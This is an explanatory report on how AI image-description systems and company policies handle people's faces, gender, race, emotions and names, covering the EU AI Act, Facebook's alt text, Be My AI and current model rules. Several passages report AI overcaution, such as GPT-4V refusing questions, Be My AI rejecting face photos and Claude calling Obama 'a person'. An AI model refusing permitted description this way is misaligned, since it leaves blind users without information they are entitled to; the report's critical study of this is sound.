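According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the main reason for singling out workplaces and schools is the imbalance of power there. An employee can't easily refuse a camera that their employer has installed. Emotion recognition elsewhere is legal but classed as high-risk, which brings extra obligations. Recital 44, one of the Act's introductory paragraphs, also gives a scientific reason for caution, listing "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" among the shortcomings of these systems. Barrett and colleagues identified the same three problems in research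 on facial expressions.

It is less clear whether the ban covers inferring intentions, such as predicting from an employee's face that they are about to resign. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers intentions as well as emotions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The law firm Freshfields includes intentions in its summary of the guidelines' scope, while the Future of Privacy Forum writes that the ban covers only inferring emotions.

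The ban has applied since February 2025. The Commission proposed amendments to the Act that November, including a delay to the high-risk rules, but none would have changed this ban.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, similarly prohibit "inference regarding an individual's emotions in the workplace and educational settings" on its own services, except when necessary for medical or safety reasons. A help page, OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, lists this among the uses that Article 5 bans and refers readers to the usage policies.

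OpenAI's policy is worded more broadly than the EU AI Act in one respect, because it doesn't mention biometric data. A manager who uploads staff emails and asks which employees are angry would seem to break OpenAI's rule, though the Act's ban doesn't cover inferences from text. The policy also applies to users outside the EU.

Both rules could affect image descriptions, though neither is specifically about them. If a blind teacher asks an app whether the pupils look bored, the app would have to infer emotions in a school, which both rules prohibit unless an exception applies. An answer such as "four pupils are looking out of the window and one has her head on the desk" describes only what is visible, and would probably be enough for the teacher.

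### When is a guess worth making?

VisualCOMET argues for inference using a picture of a man in the water, holding on to a statue. It says the caption "a man in a black shirt swimming in water" would be technically correct but would miss his struggle to stay alive. A blind reader might think he was swimming for pleasure.

However, the caption fails mainly because it leaves out the most important thing in the picture. "A man in deep water clings to a statue" doesn't state a feeling or an intention either, but it leaves little doubt that he is in trouble. Choosing better observations can provide much of what people want from an inference.

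Captions for some pictures should name the emotion. *Meme captioning* describes a system that captions the emotions of faces in memes for visually impaired people, because earlier tools overlooked those emotions. Describing a cartoon character's eyebrows instead would ruin the joke, and a wrong guess about the character's mood harms nobody. Memes made from photographs of real people are harder, but even then the reader usually wants to know what the face conveys in the meme, not how the person felt when the photograph was taken.

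Blind readers' preferences also vary. Gella and Mitchell asked for emotional content after interviewing potential users, but Be My AI users disagreed about whether its remarks on mood were welcome. Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020), in *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, found that people's preferences depended on where they came across an image. Whether a smile seems warm may well matter more to someone reading a dating profile than to someone checking a staff directory.

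The case for restraint is that blind readers often can't check a guess, as some of Bennett and colleagues' interviewees pointed out. In *The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions on Photo-Sharing Experiences* (2018), people with visual impairments used automatic descriptions in Facebook's app for seven days. The descriptions helped them recall memories and organise their photographs, but participants didn't fully trust the descriptions when choosing what to share and still preferred help from a sighted person. Readers who distrust descriptions in general still can't tell which words are guesses. For example, nothing in "a relieved woman in a blue coat" shows that the relief, unlike the coat, is inferred.

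Hedging helps with some inferences about emotion and intent. "She looks happy" is a claim about appearance, and research on the shared meanings of facial expressions gives it some support when the face is clear. "She looks as if she is about to propose" is also hedged, but a hand in a pocket gives almost no reason to mention a proposal, and the reader will probably remember the proposal despite the hedge.

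A reasonable policy would be to describe the smile by default and add "looks happy" when the reader wants to know the mood. The model should mention relief or a proposal only if it has evidence from outside the picture, and should include that evidence. If a user says the woman in the restaurant bought a ring last week, the model could suggest that she may be about to propose and give the ring as its reason.

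## What rules have companies set for describing people?

In 2016, Facebook launched automatic alt text, a tool that describes photographs on the site to blind users. The company allowed the tool to describe people as "smiling" but not as "happy". Hanley and colleagues pieced together Facebook's rules from its research paper, its website and press coverage. They didn't test the tool, so their account covers what Facebook said the tool did.

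### How 200 concepts became 97

Facebook's tool named the items it found from a fixed list rather than writing sentences. To make the list, 30 annotators went through 200,000 random photographs and picked three to ten prominent things in each. Facebook then kept 97 of the 200 most frequent concepts.

Facebook removed concepts that had disputed definitions or were hard to define visually. These included gender words, such as "man" and "girl", and adjectives it considered "fuzzy and context-dependent", such as "young" and "happy". It also removed concepts that were hard for the software to learn, such as "landmark". The annotators had apparently named gender often, as COCO's crowdworkers did, and Facebook removed those words by hand.

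The remaining concepts still gave clues about age and gender. "Baby" and "child" stayed on the list, perhaps because people agree more about who is a baby than about who is young. "Beard" and "jewelry" also stayed, and many listeners will guess a gender from either.

Facebook also required the software to be confident. If $p_c$ is the software's estimated probability that concept $c$ fits a photograph, the tool shows the concept only when

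$$p_c \ge \tau_c$$

The confidence threshold $\tau_c$ was about 0.80 for most concepts and as high as 0.98 for a few sensitive ones. A company representative said that race would need much higher confidence than usual, though the research paper doesn't mention race.

If the software's probabilities are accurate, a tag that only just passes is wrong one time in five at the 80% threshold and one time in 50 at the 98% threshold. Even the higher threshold allows many errors on Facebook, which receives 350 million images a day. Suppose 1% of those images each get one sensitive tag at exactly 98% confidence. About 70,000 of those 3.5 million tags would be wrong each day.

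### "Ten people, car"

Facebook left out gender because it is "more complex, personal, and culture-dependent than what may appear visually on photos". It also worried about offensive mistakes, and cited Google's software labelling Black people as gorillas. A wrong tag could also lead a blind user to make an inappropriate comment on a friend's photograph.

Facebook considered letting people who upload photographs check the descriptions first, but worried that this would give uploaders a lot of work and leave blind users feeling indebted. It also tried giving a confidence figure with each tag, but users found the figures "cumbersome and hard to interpret". It settled for starting every description with "Image may contain", which expresses the same level of doubt about every tag, whether it is a car or a smile.

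Many blind users wanted much more detail. The accessibility advocate Chancey Fleet called the tool "famously useless in the blind community". For a 2017 exhibition, the artist Lior Zalmanson ran famous photographs through it. It described a photograph of John F. Kennedy's car in Dallas, moments before his assassination, as "Ten people, car." The descriptions lacked detail partly because Facebook didn't think software could yet write reliable sentences, but also because Facebook had chosen to remove some words, which better software wouldn't have restored.

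Participants in Facebook's research often asked for facial recognition. Facebook at first held back to protect other users' privacy. Matt King, an accessibility specialist at the company, objected that if everyone else can see that a picture shows Donald Trump, "I should be able to know that too". Facebook later named people who had opted in. In January 2021 it raised the number of concepts to 1,200, but did not say whether its rules on gender or race had changed.

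### What a confidence score can't settle

Hanley and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty and warn companies not to confuse them. The first is technical, such as whether the software can recognise a wheelchair. The second is about the categories themselves, because people disagree about what race and gender are and how much of either is visible. The third is about salience, or whether a detail matters in this picture and to this reader.

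A wheelchair is fairly easy to recognise and define, but mentioning it could still draw needless attention to someone's disability. The label "woman" is harder to define and apply. A program can correctly predict, with 99% confidence, that most viewers would call someone a woman, but this doesn't establish the person's gender. Raising the confidence threshold from 80% to 98% reduces technical errors but doesn't solve either of these problems.

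Facebook and the museums were both willing to mention race, but under different conditions. Facebook would apparently state race if its software was confident enough, whereas the museums want the writer to know it. Museums have more time to find out. The Museum of Contemporary Art Chicago has about 2,500 pieces and can take its time over each, while Facebook describes photographs as soon as they arrive. Facebook was stricter about gender, since the museums allow "man" or "woman" when gender is clear enough.

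Describing visible features avoids some of these difficulties. A reader who hears about a halter top can privately draw a conclusion about gender, while a gender label from Facebook could embarrass the person described in front of other users. But the company still chooses which features to mention, and in a description as short as "person, red nail polish", readers will probably give the nail polish too much weight.

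In 2020 Google also removed gender labels from Cloud Vision, a service developers use to label images automatically. It stopped returning "man" and "woman" and began returning words such as "person". Google's reason was that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". By that reasoning, no confidence score would be high enough to justify a gender label. In April 2021, however, Amazon's Rekognition service was still predicting "male" or "female" from faces, and Microsoft's captions seemed to include gender in some cases and not in others.

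### The faces disappear

By 2023, software could write fluent descriptions, so companies had to decide what it should leave out. That March, OpenAI and the company Be My Eyes began testing Be My AI, which used GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that the test grew from nearly 200 blind and low-vision people to 16,000 by September, when they requested about 25,000 descriptions a day.

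Jonathan Mosen, a blind chief executive in New Zealand, was an early tester. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*, a reprint of a July 2023 New York Times report, describes his use of the app on a social media picture whose accompanying text read "woman with blond hair looking happy". He learned from the app that she was wearing a dark blue shirt and taking a selfie in a full-length mirror, and he could then ask about her shoes.

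Then the app stopped describing faces and told him they had been obscured for privacy reasons. OpenAI was worried that the model, having learned from pictures and text on the internet, could recognise public figures, roughly those with a Wikipedia page. It could also give a wrong name to someone who was almost famous, or misjudge a stranger's gender or emotional state. There was also a legal risk, because Illinois and Europe require consent for using biometric data such as faceprints.

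Other companies were cautious too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, Microsoft's Bing Chat blurred uploaded pictures of people, and Google's chatbot Bard deleted them. Google's rule depended on the product, though, as its visual search tool, Lens, still identified OpenAI's chief executive from a photograph.

In September 2023, Be My AI switched from blurring faces to rejecting pictures that contained them. David Redmond, a blind user who writes for the charity Vision Ireland, describes furious arguments in Facebook groups. On the forum AppleVis (2023), one tester called the policy discrimination. Redmond thought some of the anger became irrational and the privacy concerns had a basis. The app had once described someone's hair as messy, and once given him a person's name without his asking.

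Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) supported the testers and distinguished basic descriptions from "facial identification", which the block had treated alike. The company wanted basic descriptions so that blind people could enjoy family photographs or check their own appearance. It wasn't asking for facial identification, which it agreed raised difficult legal questions.

The faces came back the next day, and there are two accounts of why. In a Be My Eyes (2024) press release, vice chair Bryan Bashin said that feedback from 19,000 blind testers convinced OpenAI to allow fuller descriptions. But Lonergan (2023) reports that the company's founder, Hans Jørgen Wiberg, told Vision Ireland that they got around the problem by blocking the feature in Illinois. Both could be true, since the feedback may have been the reason to act and the Illinois block may have made it legally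 safer.

OpenAI's system card, dated a week later, adopted the same distinction. The app would describe the features of faces and people "without identifying people by name". OpenAI added that it hoped one day to let blind people identify others as sighted people do.

### Questions that GPT-4V had to refuse

The system card also describes rules for everyone else who used GPT-4V. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests to identify someone, requests about sensitive traits such as age and race, and requests for ungrounded inferences, which it defined as those "not justified by the information the user has provided", in the image or the text. Its examples were "who is more dangerous?" and "what job does she have?"

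The second example shows why the definition is hard to apply. A woman's job usually isn't visible, but it may be if she is wearing a firefighter's uniform and holding a hose. A user could also mention her job in the prompt. In either case, an answer about her job would be grounded by OpenAI's definition, so a model that refuses every question about jobs would be too strict. OpenAI called its approach conservative and hoped to relax it for low-risk questions.

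The company tested identification with public collections of photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and with pictures of employees, who stood in for private people. It found it could get the model to refuse more than 98% of these requests and never name anyone correctly. The model also refused every request in the test of ungrounded inferences.

These figures count refusals as successes. They don't show how often the model refused a reasonable question, or what information it gave unprompted. Xie and colleagues found that Be My AI often mentioned gender and age and tended to end its descriptions with a comment on mood. Redmond jokingly asked it whether "David" in a photograph was a fine specimen of a man. It replied that David seemed well-presented and had "a pleasant demeanor". Redmond had supplied the name, so the app didn't identify anyone, but it did judge a man's manner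 from one picture.

OpenAI asked, but did not answer, whether models should identify public figures such as Alan Turing, whether they should infer gender, race or emotion from pictures, and whether blind users should get special consideration.

### "Completely face blind"

Anthropic gave its model Claude a simpler rule about names. *Anthropic Release Notes* (Willison, 2024) quotes it from the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives before a conversation begins: "Claude always responds as if it is completely face blind". If a user says who is in the picture, Claude can talk about that person but must not confirm that the face matches. The published prompt applied to Anthropic's chat products, not to developers who reach the model directly.

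Under the "as if" wording, users can't tell whether Claude doesn't know who is in a picture or knows and won't say. A blind user who hears "a person at a lectern" may conclude that the speaker isn't well known.

A rule about names also leaves open how to describe a person in other ways. For a July 2025 post on his blog, minimaxir (2025), Max Woolf asked six models to name any notable people in four images. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to name anyone. It described Woolf as "a young man wearing a gray North Face jacket", using two words that Facebook had taken off its list. It described Barack Obama as "a person".

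### What the rules say in late 2026

Companies now set rules for describing people in usage policies, which cover what customers may do, in system prompts, which contain instructions for the model, and in product documentation, which describes what developers can expect. A ban in a usage policy doesn't necessarily affect how a model answers "describe this image".

OpenAI's current usage policies ban building facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. They also ban classifying people by their personal traits or biometric data, including by "inferring sensitive attributes". A dating site that sorted its members' photos by apparent race would seem to break this rule. The rule probably isn't aimed at a blind woman who asks what her date looks like, but its broad wording leaves some doubt. OpenAI's help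 page on the EU's AI Act also lists inferring race or religious beliefs from biometric data as a banned practice.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the model from answering requests for private or sensitive information about people, even when that information is online. For public figures, the model should give information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. The examples are about contact details, such as giving a mayor's office number but not her personal one. The privacy rule doesn't mention photographs, but by analogy the model might name a mayor who is giving a speech and refuse to name a passer-by. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*, in a version from September 2026, lists ten limitations, including rotated text and chess positions, but none about people.

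Anthropic's clearest statement is in an August 2025 copy of its developer documentation, where it warns that Claude will refuse to name people in pictures. Anthropic says an earlier version of its usage policy barred businesses from using its products for facial recognition to track or target people. A mid-2026 version, archived by ConductAtlas, includes facial recognition in a ban on misusing private information or collecting it without permission.

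Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1, doesn't include the face-blind instruction, but two other instructions could affect descriptions of people. Claude should avoid "claims about any individual's mental state, conditions, or motivation", and shouldn't speculate about motives unless someone specifically asks. For the woman smiling in the restaurant, this would favour "smiling" over "happy" or "about to propose". But these instructions appear among rules on users' wellbeing, next to guidance on diagnosis and self-harm, so Anthropic was probably thinking of conversations, not captions.

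Under the other instruction, Claude shouldn't use a name that the user hasn't given, even if an email address suggests one. According to the prompt, a name is "a claim about who someone is", which Claude can't verify. The same reasoning would apply to a face, though the prompt doesn't mention faces. It lists an "image_reminder" among the messages that Anthropic can add to a conversation but doesn't include the reminder's wording, so there may be further rules about pictures.

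The evidence on Google's and Meta's current chatbots is about their behaviour. In Woolf's test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named everyone notable, including four actors on a film poster newer than its training data. Meta's Llama 4 Scout named Obama, named Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan in the wrong order, and guessed the cast of an earlier film for the poster. Both models reported nobody notable in Woolf's own photograph, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 declined to identify anyone in any of the four pictures. The test was small and informal, and newer models have since replaced these, but it shows that by 2025 Google no longer treated every face as Bard had.

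| Company | Naming people in pictures | Sensitive traits, feelings and motives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No facial recognition databases without consent; no real-time identification in public (November 2026) | No classifying people by inferring sensitive attributes (November 2026) |
| Anthropic | Claude refuses (August 2025) | Claude avoids claims about mental states and motives; not specific to images (September 2026) |
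| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash named public figures in a test (July 2025) | Cloud Vision gives no gender labels (2020) |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout named some public figures in the same test (July 2025) | Facebook's alt text leaves out gender (2016) |

Amazon's Nova models will also refuse to identify or name anyone in images, documents or videos, according to AWS's *Image understanding limitations*.

Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service* (2024) forbids customers from inferring gender, race, nationality, religion or "specific age". It makes an exception for age range, hair colour and "mouth state", which presumably covers an open mouth and perhaps a smile. It also forbids inferring emotional states from facial expressions. A customer's app could therefore describe "an older person with grey hair", but "a 70-year-old woman" would break the rules on age and gender. Cooper Hewitt's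 writers could also use the first description, but the code is stricter than the museum on gender because it makes no exception for cases where gender is clear.

### Who benefits from each rule?

Refusing to name a stranger protects the person in the picture. If a user has photographed someone at a protest and wants to find out where they live, a correct name is more dangerous to that person than a wrong one. Facebook's method of waiting until the software is confident doesn't work for names, because more accurate software puts strangers at greater risk.

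The case for refusing to identify people is weaker for public figures. Obama loses nothing when a blind reader learns that he is in a campaign photograph. A blanket refusal mostly spares the company from deciding who counts as public and from misidentifying people. In Woolf's test, for example, Mistral's model identified Priscilla Chan, Mark Zuckerberg's wife, as Sheryl Sandberg, a former Meta executive. Still, deciding who counts as public is difficult. Robin Hale, the activist in the invented news caption, has agreed to appear in one newspaper, but that doesn't mean Hale wants software to recognise that face in other people's photographs.

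Redmond compares the problem to guide dogs. A blind passenger's right to bring a dog into a taxi outweighs the driver's objection to animals, and Redmond asks whether a blind person's right to a description might similarly outweigh a stranger's wish not to have software analyse their face. He thinks society hasn't decided. King's remark about Trump suggests narrowing the question by asking what a sighted person would learn by looking. A sighted person on a train would see a stranger's grey hair and smile but wouldn't learn their name, though they would recognise a president or a friend. This argument supports describing faces and naming presidents, but it doesn't support naming strangers. For friends, it supports something like Facebook's opt-in system, which only names people who have agreed.

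Leaving out gender also protects the person shown from misrepresentation, which had hurt most of the transgender and non-binary people Bennett and colleagues interviewed. But it leaves blind readers without the guess about gender that sighted people still make from the photograph. Facebook presented its rule partly as protection for readers too, since a wrong tag could embarrass them. Evidently, some of the readers who asked for more detail didn't want that protection.

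Be My Eyes blocks face descriptions for users in Illinois to protect itself from lawsuits. The block was still in place in an August 2026 copy of its *Using Be My AI*. It depends on where the user is, not on who is in the photograph, so someone in Ohio can still get a description of a face from Chicago. The company believes that its descriptions are legal, but the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act has cost other companies hundreds of millions of dollars, and a lawsuit could threaten the service for everyone else.

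The legal risk may have fallen since then. The help page calls the 2008 law 15 years old, so the company probably wrote that answer in 2023. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) explains that courts and the Illinois legislature began to side with defendants in 2023 and 2024. In *Zellmer v. Meta*, a federal appeals court dismissed a man's claim because Meta couldn't have used its scan of his face to identify him. This is close to Be My Eyes' distinction between describing and identifying. But Illinois courts don't have to follow that ruling, so a small company could reasonably remain cautious.

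Sometimes the person reading the description is also the person in the photo. A blind man who photographs himself before a job interview needs nobody else's consent, yet the 2023 block would have rejected his picture too. A description could still hurt him, though, if it is wrong or judges his looks. *Blind users can use AI models as virtual mirrors* reports that one user heard descriptions of his hair colour and facial expressions that didn't match his own understanding, and said that this "can make you feel insecure". Psychologists worry that judgements of beauty could contribute to depression and anxiety, particularly in people who can't check them in a mirror. A rule against naming people doesn't address these risks. He would benefit more from a model that describes his collar and hair accurately and doesn't say whether he looks good unless he asks.

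## How could the intended way of describing people be specified?

Suppose a company decides that its model should call a stranger "a person" unless the user or the page supplies a gender. The company could clean up the captions the model learns from, give annotators stricter instructions, or block certain words in the output. It could also write the rule down and train the model to follow it, vary the rule by what the description is for, or let readers and the people in the photographs choose how people are described. Most real systems would combine several of these methods, but each has its own drawbacks and ways of failing.

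### Cleaning up the captions

Developers can remove captions that contain guesses or have software rewrite them, as Google did when it replaced names with words like "actor" in Conceptual Captions. There is good evidence that changes to captions carry over to models trained on them. Hirota and colleagues' captioning model mentioned objects that weren't in the image more than four times as often when trained on ShareGPT4V's captions as when trained on COCO's.

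Even a partial rewrite could have a large effect. In the invented example of people at microphones, 60% of captions had "man", 25% "person" and 15% "woman". Suppose software picks a share $q$ of the gendered captions at random and changes the word to "person". A model that learns the new shares and always writes the likeliest word will switch from "man" to "person" when

$$0.25+0.75q > 0.60(1-q)$$

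That happens once $q$ passes about 0.26, so rewriting just over a quarter of the gendered captions would change the model's word for all of these pictures. But the model would still answer "man" if it had to choose between "man" and "woman".

The main drawback of rewriting is that it removes facts along with guesses. Software usually can't tell whether a writer guessed a label such as "disabled" or asked the person, so it would have to delete every such label or keep them all. Filtering can also change who appears in the corpus, as when CLIP filtering increased the surplus of men in CommonPool. Changing a rule also means retraining the model, so this option suits settled rules, such as not making up names, better than disputed rules about race.

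### Annotators' own judgements or one rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that people who build datasets should decide whether they want annotators to give their own judgements or to learn one rule and apply it whatever they personally think. They call the first paradigm descriptive and the second prescriptive. A descriptive dataset keeps the annotators' disagreements.

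Suppose five annotators are shown the protest photograph, and three would call the speaker a "man", one would say "woman" and one "can't tell". A dataset meant to capture their own judgements would record all five answers, which is useful for studying how viewers perceive the speaker. If the rule is to write "person" unless some text gives the gender, all five should write "person", and an annotator who writes "man" has made a mistake.

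The researchers compared the two approaches by asking three groups of 20 annotators to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
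| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{P-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if annotators had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. For the first group, the published figures imply a $P_e$ of about 0.67. Annotators would have agreed on about two-thirds of the posts by chance, so the observed 73.9% is only slightly better.

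The short definition didn't help at all. This may be why Flickr30K's one-line ban on unfounded assumptions had so little effect, although sorting posts into two categories is a much simpler task than writing a caption. High agreement also doesn't show that the rule is good. Twenty well-trained annotators could all call every wheelchair user "disabled" because they were following the guidelines.

COCO did neither, since its instructions don't mention gender. Röttger and colleagues call this an "undesirable middle ground" because the resulting annotations neither represent a range of beliefs nor apply one consistently.

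Applying one rule takes a lot of work, because someone has to write the guidelines, train annotators and revise the text whenever a disagreement exposes a gap. Facebook's guidelines for content moderators had reached 300 pages by 2021. Gaps always remain, and annotators fill them with their own judgement. Surveying people's own judgements is expensive too, because a representative sample can take dozens or hundreds of annotators for each item. Röttger and colleagues cite a study that used 641 annotators for 15 examples. If the developers then take a majority vote, they discard the minority views.

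It makes sense to survey blind readers and people who are often misdescribed before writing guidelines for describing people, since a rule that only the developers chose may suit nobody else. Bennett and colleagues' interviews are a small start. Their participants preferred concrete visual details, and annotators could learn a rule based on that preference.

### Blocking words and setting thresholds

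Blocking words takes much less work. A company can remove "man" and "woman" from a list of labels in an afternoon, and anyone can check that they are gone. Facebook did this in 2016 and also required higher confidence for some sensitive concepts.

Blocking words works best for software that picks labels from a fixed list. A model that writes sentences can still express gender through "bride", "grandmother" or "his", and in Spanish even "speaker" is usually either masculine (*orador*) or feminine (*oradora*). A filter that blocks "disabled" could also stop the model from reading out a placard about disabled people's rights. Wan and colleagues' ratings show that features such as a square jaw can suggest a gender without any blocked word.

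Blocking a request can also insult the people the block is supposed to protect. Jang (2025), who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, gives an example in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Before the company launched a new image generator in ChatGPT, the model had refused requests such as "make this person's eyes look more Asian" and "make this person heavier". Jang says the refusals unintentionally implied that these attributes were "inherently offensive". OpenAI moved away from blanket refusals and tried to separate its employees' discomfort from the potential for real harm.

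Her examples are about editing pictures, but the argument also applies to describing them. A blind user might ask whether the woman in an advertisement is Black. If the model refuses to discuss her skin but describes red hair and freckles in the next advertisement, it treats dark skin as shameful. A better answer would describe her skin and hair and explain that the picture doesn't show how she identifies.

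Leaving out race when nobody asked about it is less insulting than an explicit refusal, but the reader can't tell that anything is missing. Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, a model must not quietly follow a higher-level instruction that changes its answer if doing so would mislead the user, unless the instruction is confidential. An app could follow the same principle by telling new users once that it doesn't guess gender or race, which would be less tiresome than a disclaimer on every photograph.

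### Writing the behaviour down

A written specification sets out how a company wants its model to behave, and the company then trains and tests the model against it. Examples include OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec combines hard rules, which users and developers can't override, with defaults, which they can. Some defaults can be overridden only by an explicit instruction, while others, such as tone, can change with the context.

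How binding an instruction is could matter as much as its wording. If "don't guess gender" were a hard rule, a blind user who explicitly asked how a sighted stranger would probably perceive someone would get no answer. If it were a default that context could change, a few example captions might undo it, as happened with one model in Xiang and colleagues' tests. A default that only an explicit request can change seems best for gender and race.

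Besides the privacy rule, several of OpenAI's existing principles bear on descriptions of people. Under the fairness rule in the October 2025 version, the model should apply the same standards to similar cases and, when helping someone make a decision, show no preference based on protected traits. In OpenAI's example, identical proofs by students called Mike and Maria must get the same score. By analogy, a model that mentions a Black speaker's race should also mention a white speaker's. But it could also satisfy the rule by mentioning nobody's race, so fairness doesn't settle the dispute between Girma and the BBC.

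Under the same version, the model should avoid subjective terms on sensitive topics when an objective stance is appropriate. This rule favours "smiling" over "radiant", though OpenAI wrote it mainly for factual, moral and political questions.

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as organised around five values, including care and faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care involves attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. A photograph's description clearly affects the person shown, but the professional norms for alt text conflict. The BBC's writers mention race only when it is relevant, while DigitalNC's staff state it whenever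 they know it.

The update also adds a subsection on using context. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises it as adjusting to a user's history without overgeneralising, overriding the details of the request or giving away private information. He thinks many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

Anthropic relies less on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they generally prefer good judgement because rules can't anticipate every situation. They also worry that narrow rules could generalise badly. A model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the user, might come to see itself as caring more about "covering myself" than about the user's needs.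 Training a model to refuse every question about race could plausibly have a similar effect, and make it evasive about other topics too.

Askell and colleagues' constitution for Claude distinguishes the people Claude acts for from others whose interests it should still weigh, such as third parties in a conversation. A stranger in a photograph seems to belong in the second group. Unhelpful answers also have downsides under the constitution, so Claude can't simply protect the stranger by giving a blind reader no description.

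These principles cover whom a model should consider, but they leave open whether to call the grey-haired speaker a man, whether to volunteer race or age, and when a wheelchair is relevant. An example of a hard case would help more than another general principle. Suppose a blind user uploads a photograph and asks, "What does my new boss look like?" A good answer might be "Your boss has brown skin and short black hair, and is wearing a navy suit." The specification could also list two bad answers, one that calls the boss "a confident man" and one that declines to describe people.

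The evidence that specifications work is mostly indirect. Panda and colleagues reduced speculation about disability by training models on preferred descriptions. OpenAI reports that its newer models comply better with the Model Spec overall, though part of the gain comes from judging older models against newer policies. To test compliance, OpenAI uses a small number of scenarios for as many of the document's statements as possible, so subjects the document covers only in general terms will probably get little testing.

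OpenAI also says its models fall short because training can lag behind the written specification, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, miss unusual cases, or produce the right answers for the wrong reasons. For instance, a model might learn to write "person" when asked to "describe this image" but go back to "man" when asked for alt text.

### Matching the description to its purpose

Defaults could also differ by purpose. A news site's software could request alt text and send the article along with the picture, while an app for blind users could request a fuller description.

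People describe pictures differently when the description serves a purpose. Ilinykh and colleagues tested this with a text game in which two players move between rooms and try to meet. Each player sees only a photograph of their own room, so they have to describe it to find out whether they are in the same place. The researchers took 33 images from 25 games and asked other workers to caption them using instructions adapted from COCO's.

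| | Captions without a task | Descriptions during the game |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 132 | 268 |
| Average length in words and punctuation marks | 12.5 | 8.6 |
| Average mentions of the room or an object in it | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Common adjectives | clean, small, large, empty, beautiful | white, blue, red, left, small |

The players wrote less but mentioned about twice as many things. Workers without a task used "beautiful" eight times and "nice" seven times, and one remarked that the floor looked clean enough to eat off. The players never used either word, presumably because such words don't help anyone find the right kitchen.

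This was a small pilot with pictures of rooms. With pictures of people, the same game would reward any detail that sets someone apart, which could include race or a wheelchair. Writers concentrate on the details the task requires, and those aren't always what the person in the picture would want mentioned.

In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* (2022), Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues asked blind and low-vision people to rate descriptions and found that they highly valued contextual information. Automatic measures based only on the picture and its description did not reflect this preference.

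The purpose of a description is often unclear from the request. A user who uploads a photograph and types "describe this" may be writing a news story or checking a date's appearance, and someone who wants to track down a protester can claim to be sorting a family album. More context can also encourage speculation, as it did when Panda and colleagues' prompts mentioned a disability. Descriptions can also reach people they weren't written for. If a cousin copies a detailed private description into a public post, strangers may learn about a disability that the person shown wanted only family to know about.

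### Letting people choose

The last option gives some control to the reader or the person in the picture. A reader could ask for skin tone in every description, or for no remarks on mood. The person in the picture could supply the words they want others to use to describe them.

Both groups have good reason to want this. Users of Be My AI disagreed about its comments on mood, so any single default would annoy some of them. Everyone Bennett and colleagues interviewed wanted to be described in their own words.

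The reader's settings are fairly easy to build, although many people never change a default. Following the preferences of the person in the picture is harder, because an app has to know who that person is before it can look up their preferences. Face recognition would solve this but create a bigger privacy problem. According to Jang, OpenAI didn't want to decide who was important enough to count as a public figure in image generation, so it created an opt-out list for anyone its models could depict. A similar list for descriptions would require the software to recognise the people who had opted out.

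Attaching the preferred words to the photograph or post would be safer. Robin Hale could publish a picture with the note "disabled woman, she/her", and any app that opened the file could use those words. This wouldn't help with pictures taken by strangers. Someone could also attach a false or insulting note to another person's photograph, so apps should treat such notes as evidence rather than commands. The October 2025 Model Spec similarly gives instructions inside images no authority by default.

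A reader may want a description to include a guess about gender that the person shown would hate. One reasonable compromise would be to let the reader decide how much visible detail to include and let the person shown choose the identity labels. If that person hasn't chosen any, the description would mention only what is visible.

### One photograph in three settings

The invented protest photograph shows how much these options differ in practice. Suppose it appears in three places:

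- A news site needs alt text for an article about the Leeds rally. The visible caption already names Robin Hale.
- Hale's blind cousin asks an app to describe the picture, which is in an album called "Robin in Leeds".
- A recruiter uploads it from Hale's online portfolio to a tool that summarises applicants' experience of public speaking.

For the last option, assume that Hale uses "disabled woman" with the press and family but shares only her name with employers, and that her cousin has asked for descriptions of appearance but not mood.

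| Option | News page | Family album | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten captions | A person in a wheelchair speaks at a protest. | The same | The same |
| Annotator instructions | A person with short grey hair sits in a wheelchair and speaks into a microphone. Behind them, a crowd holds placards that read "Access now". | The same | The same |
| Blocked words and thresholds | Image may contain: person, wheelchair, microphone, crowd. | The same | The same |
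| Written specification | Person in a wheelchair speaking into a microphone, with a crowd holding "Access now" placards | Going by the album's name, this may be Robin. The speaker has short grey hair and is in a wheelchair, in front of a crowd with "Access now" placards. | A person speaks into a microphone at an event with a crowd. |
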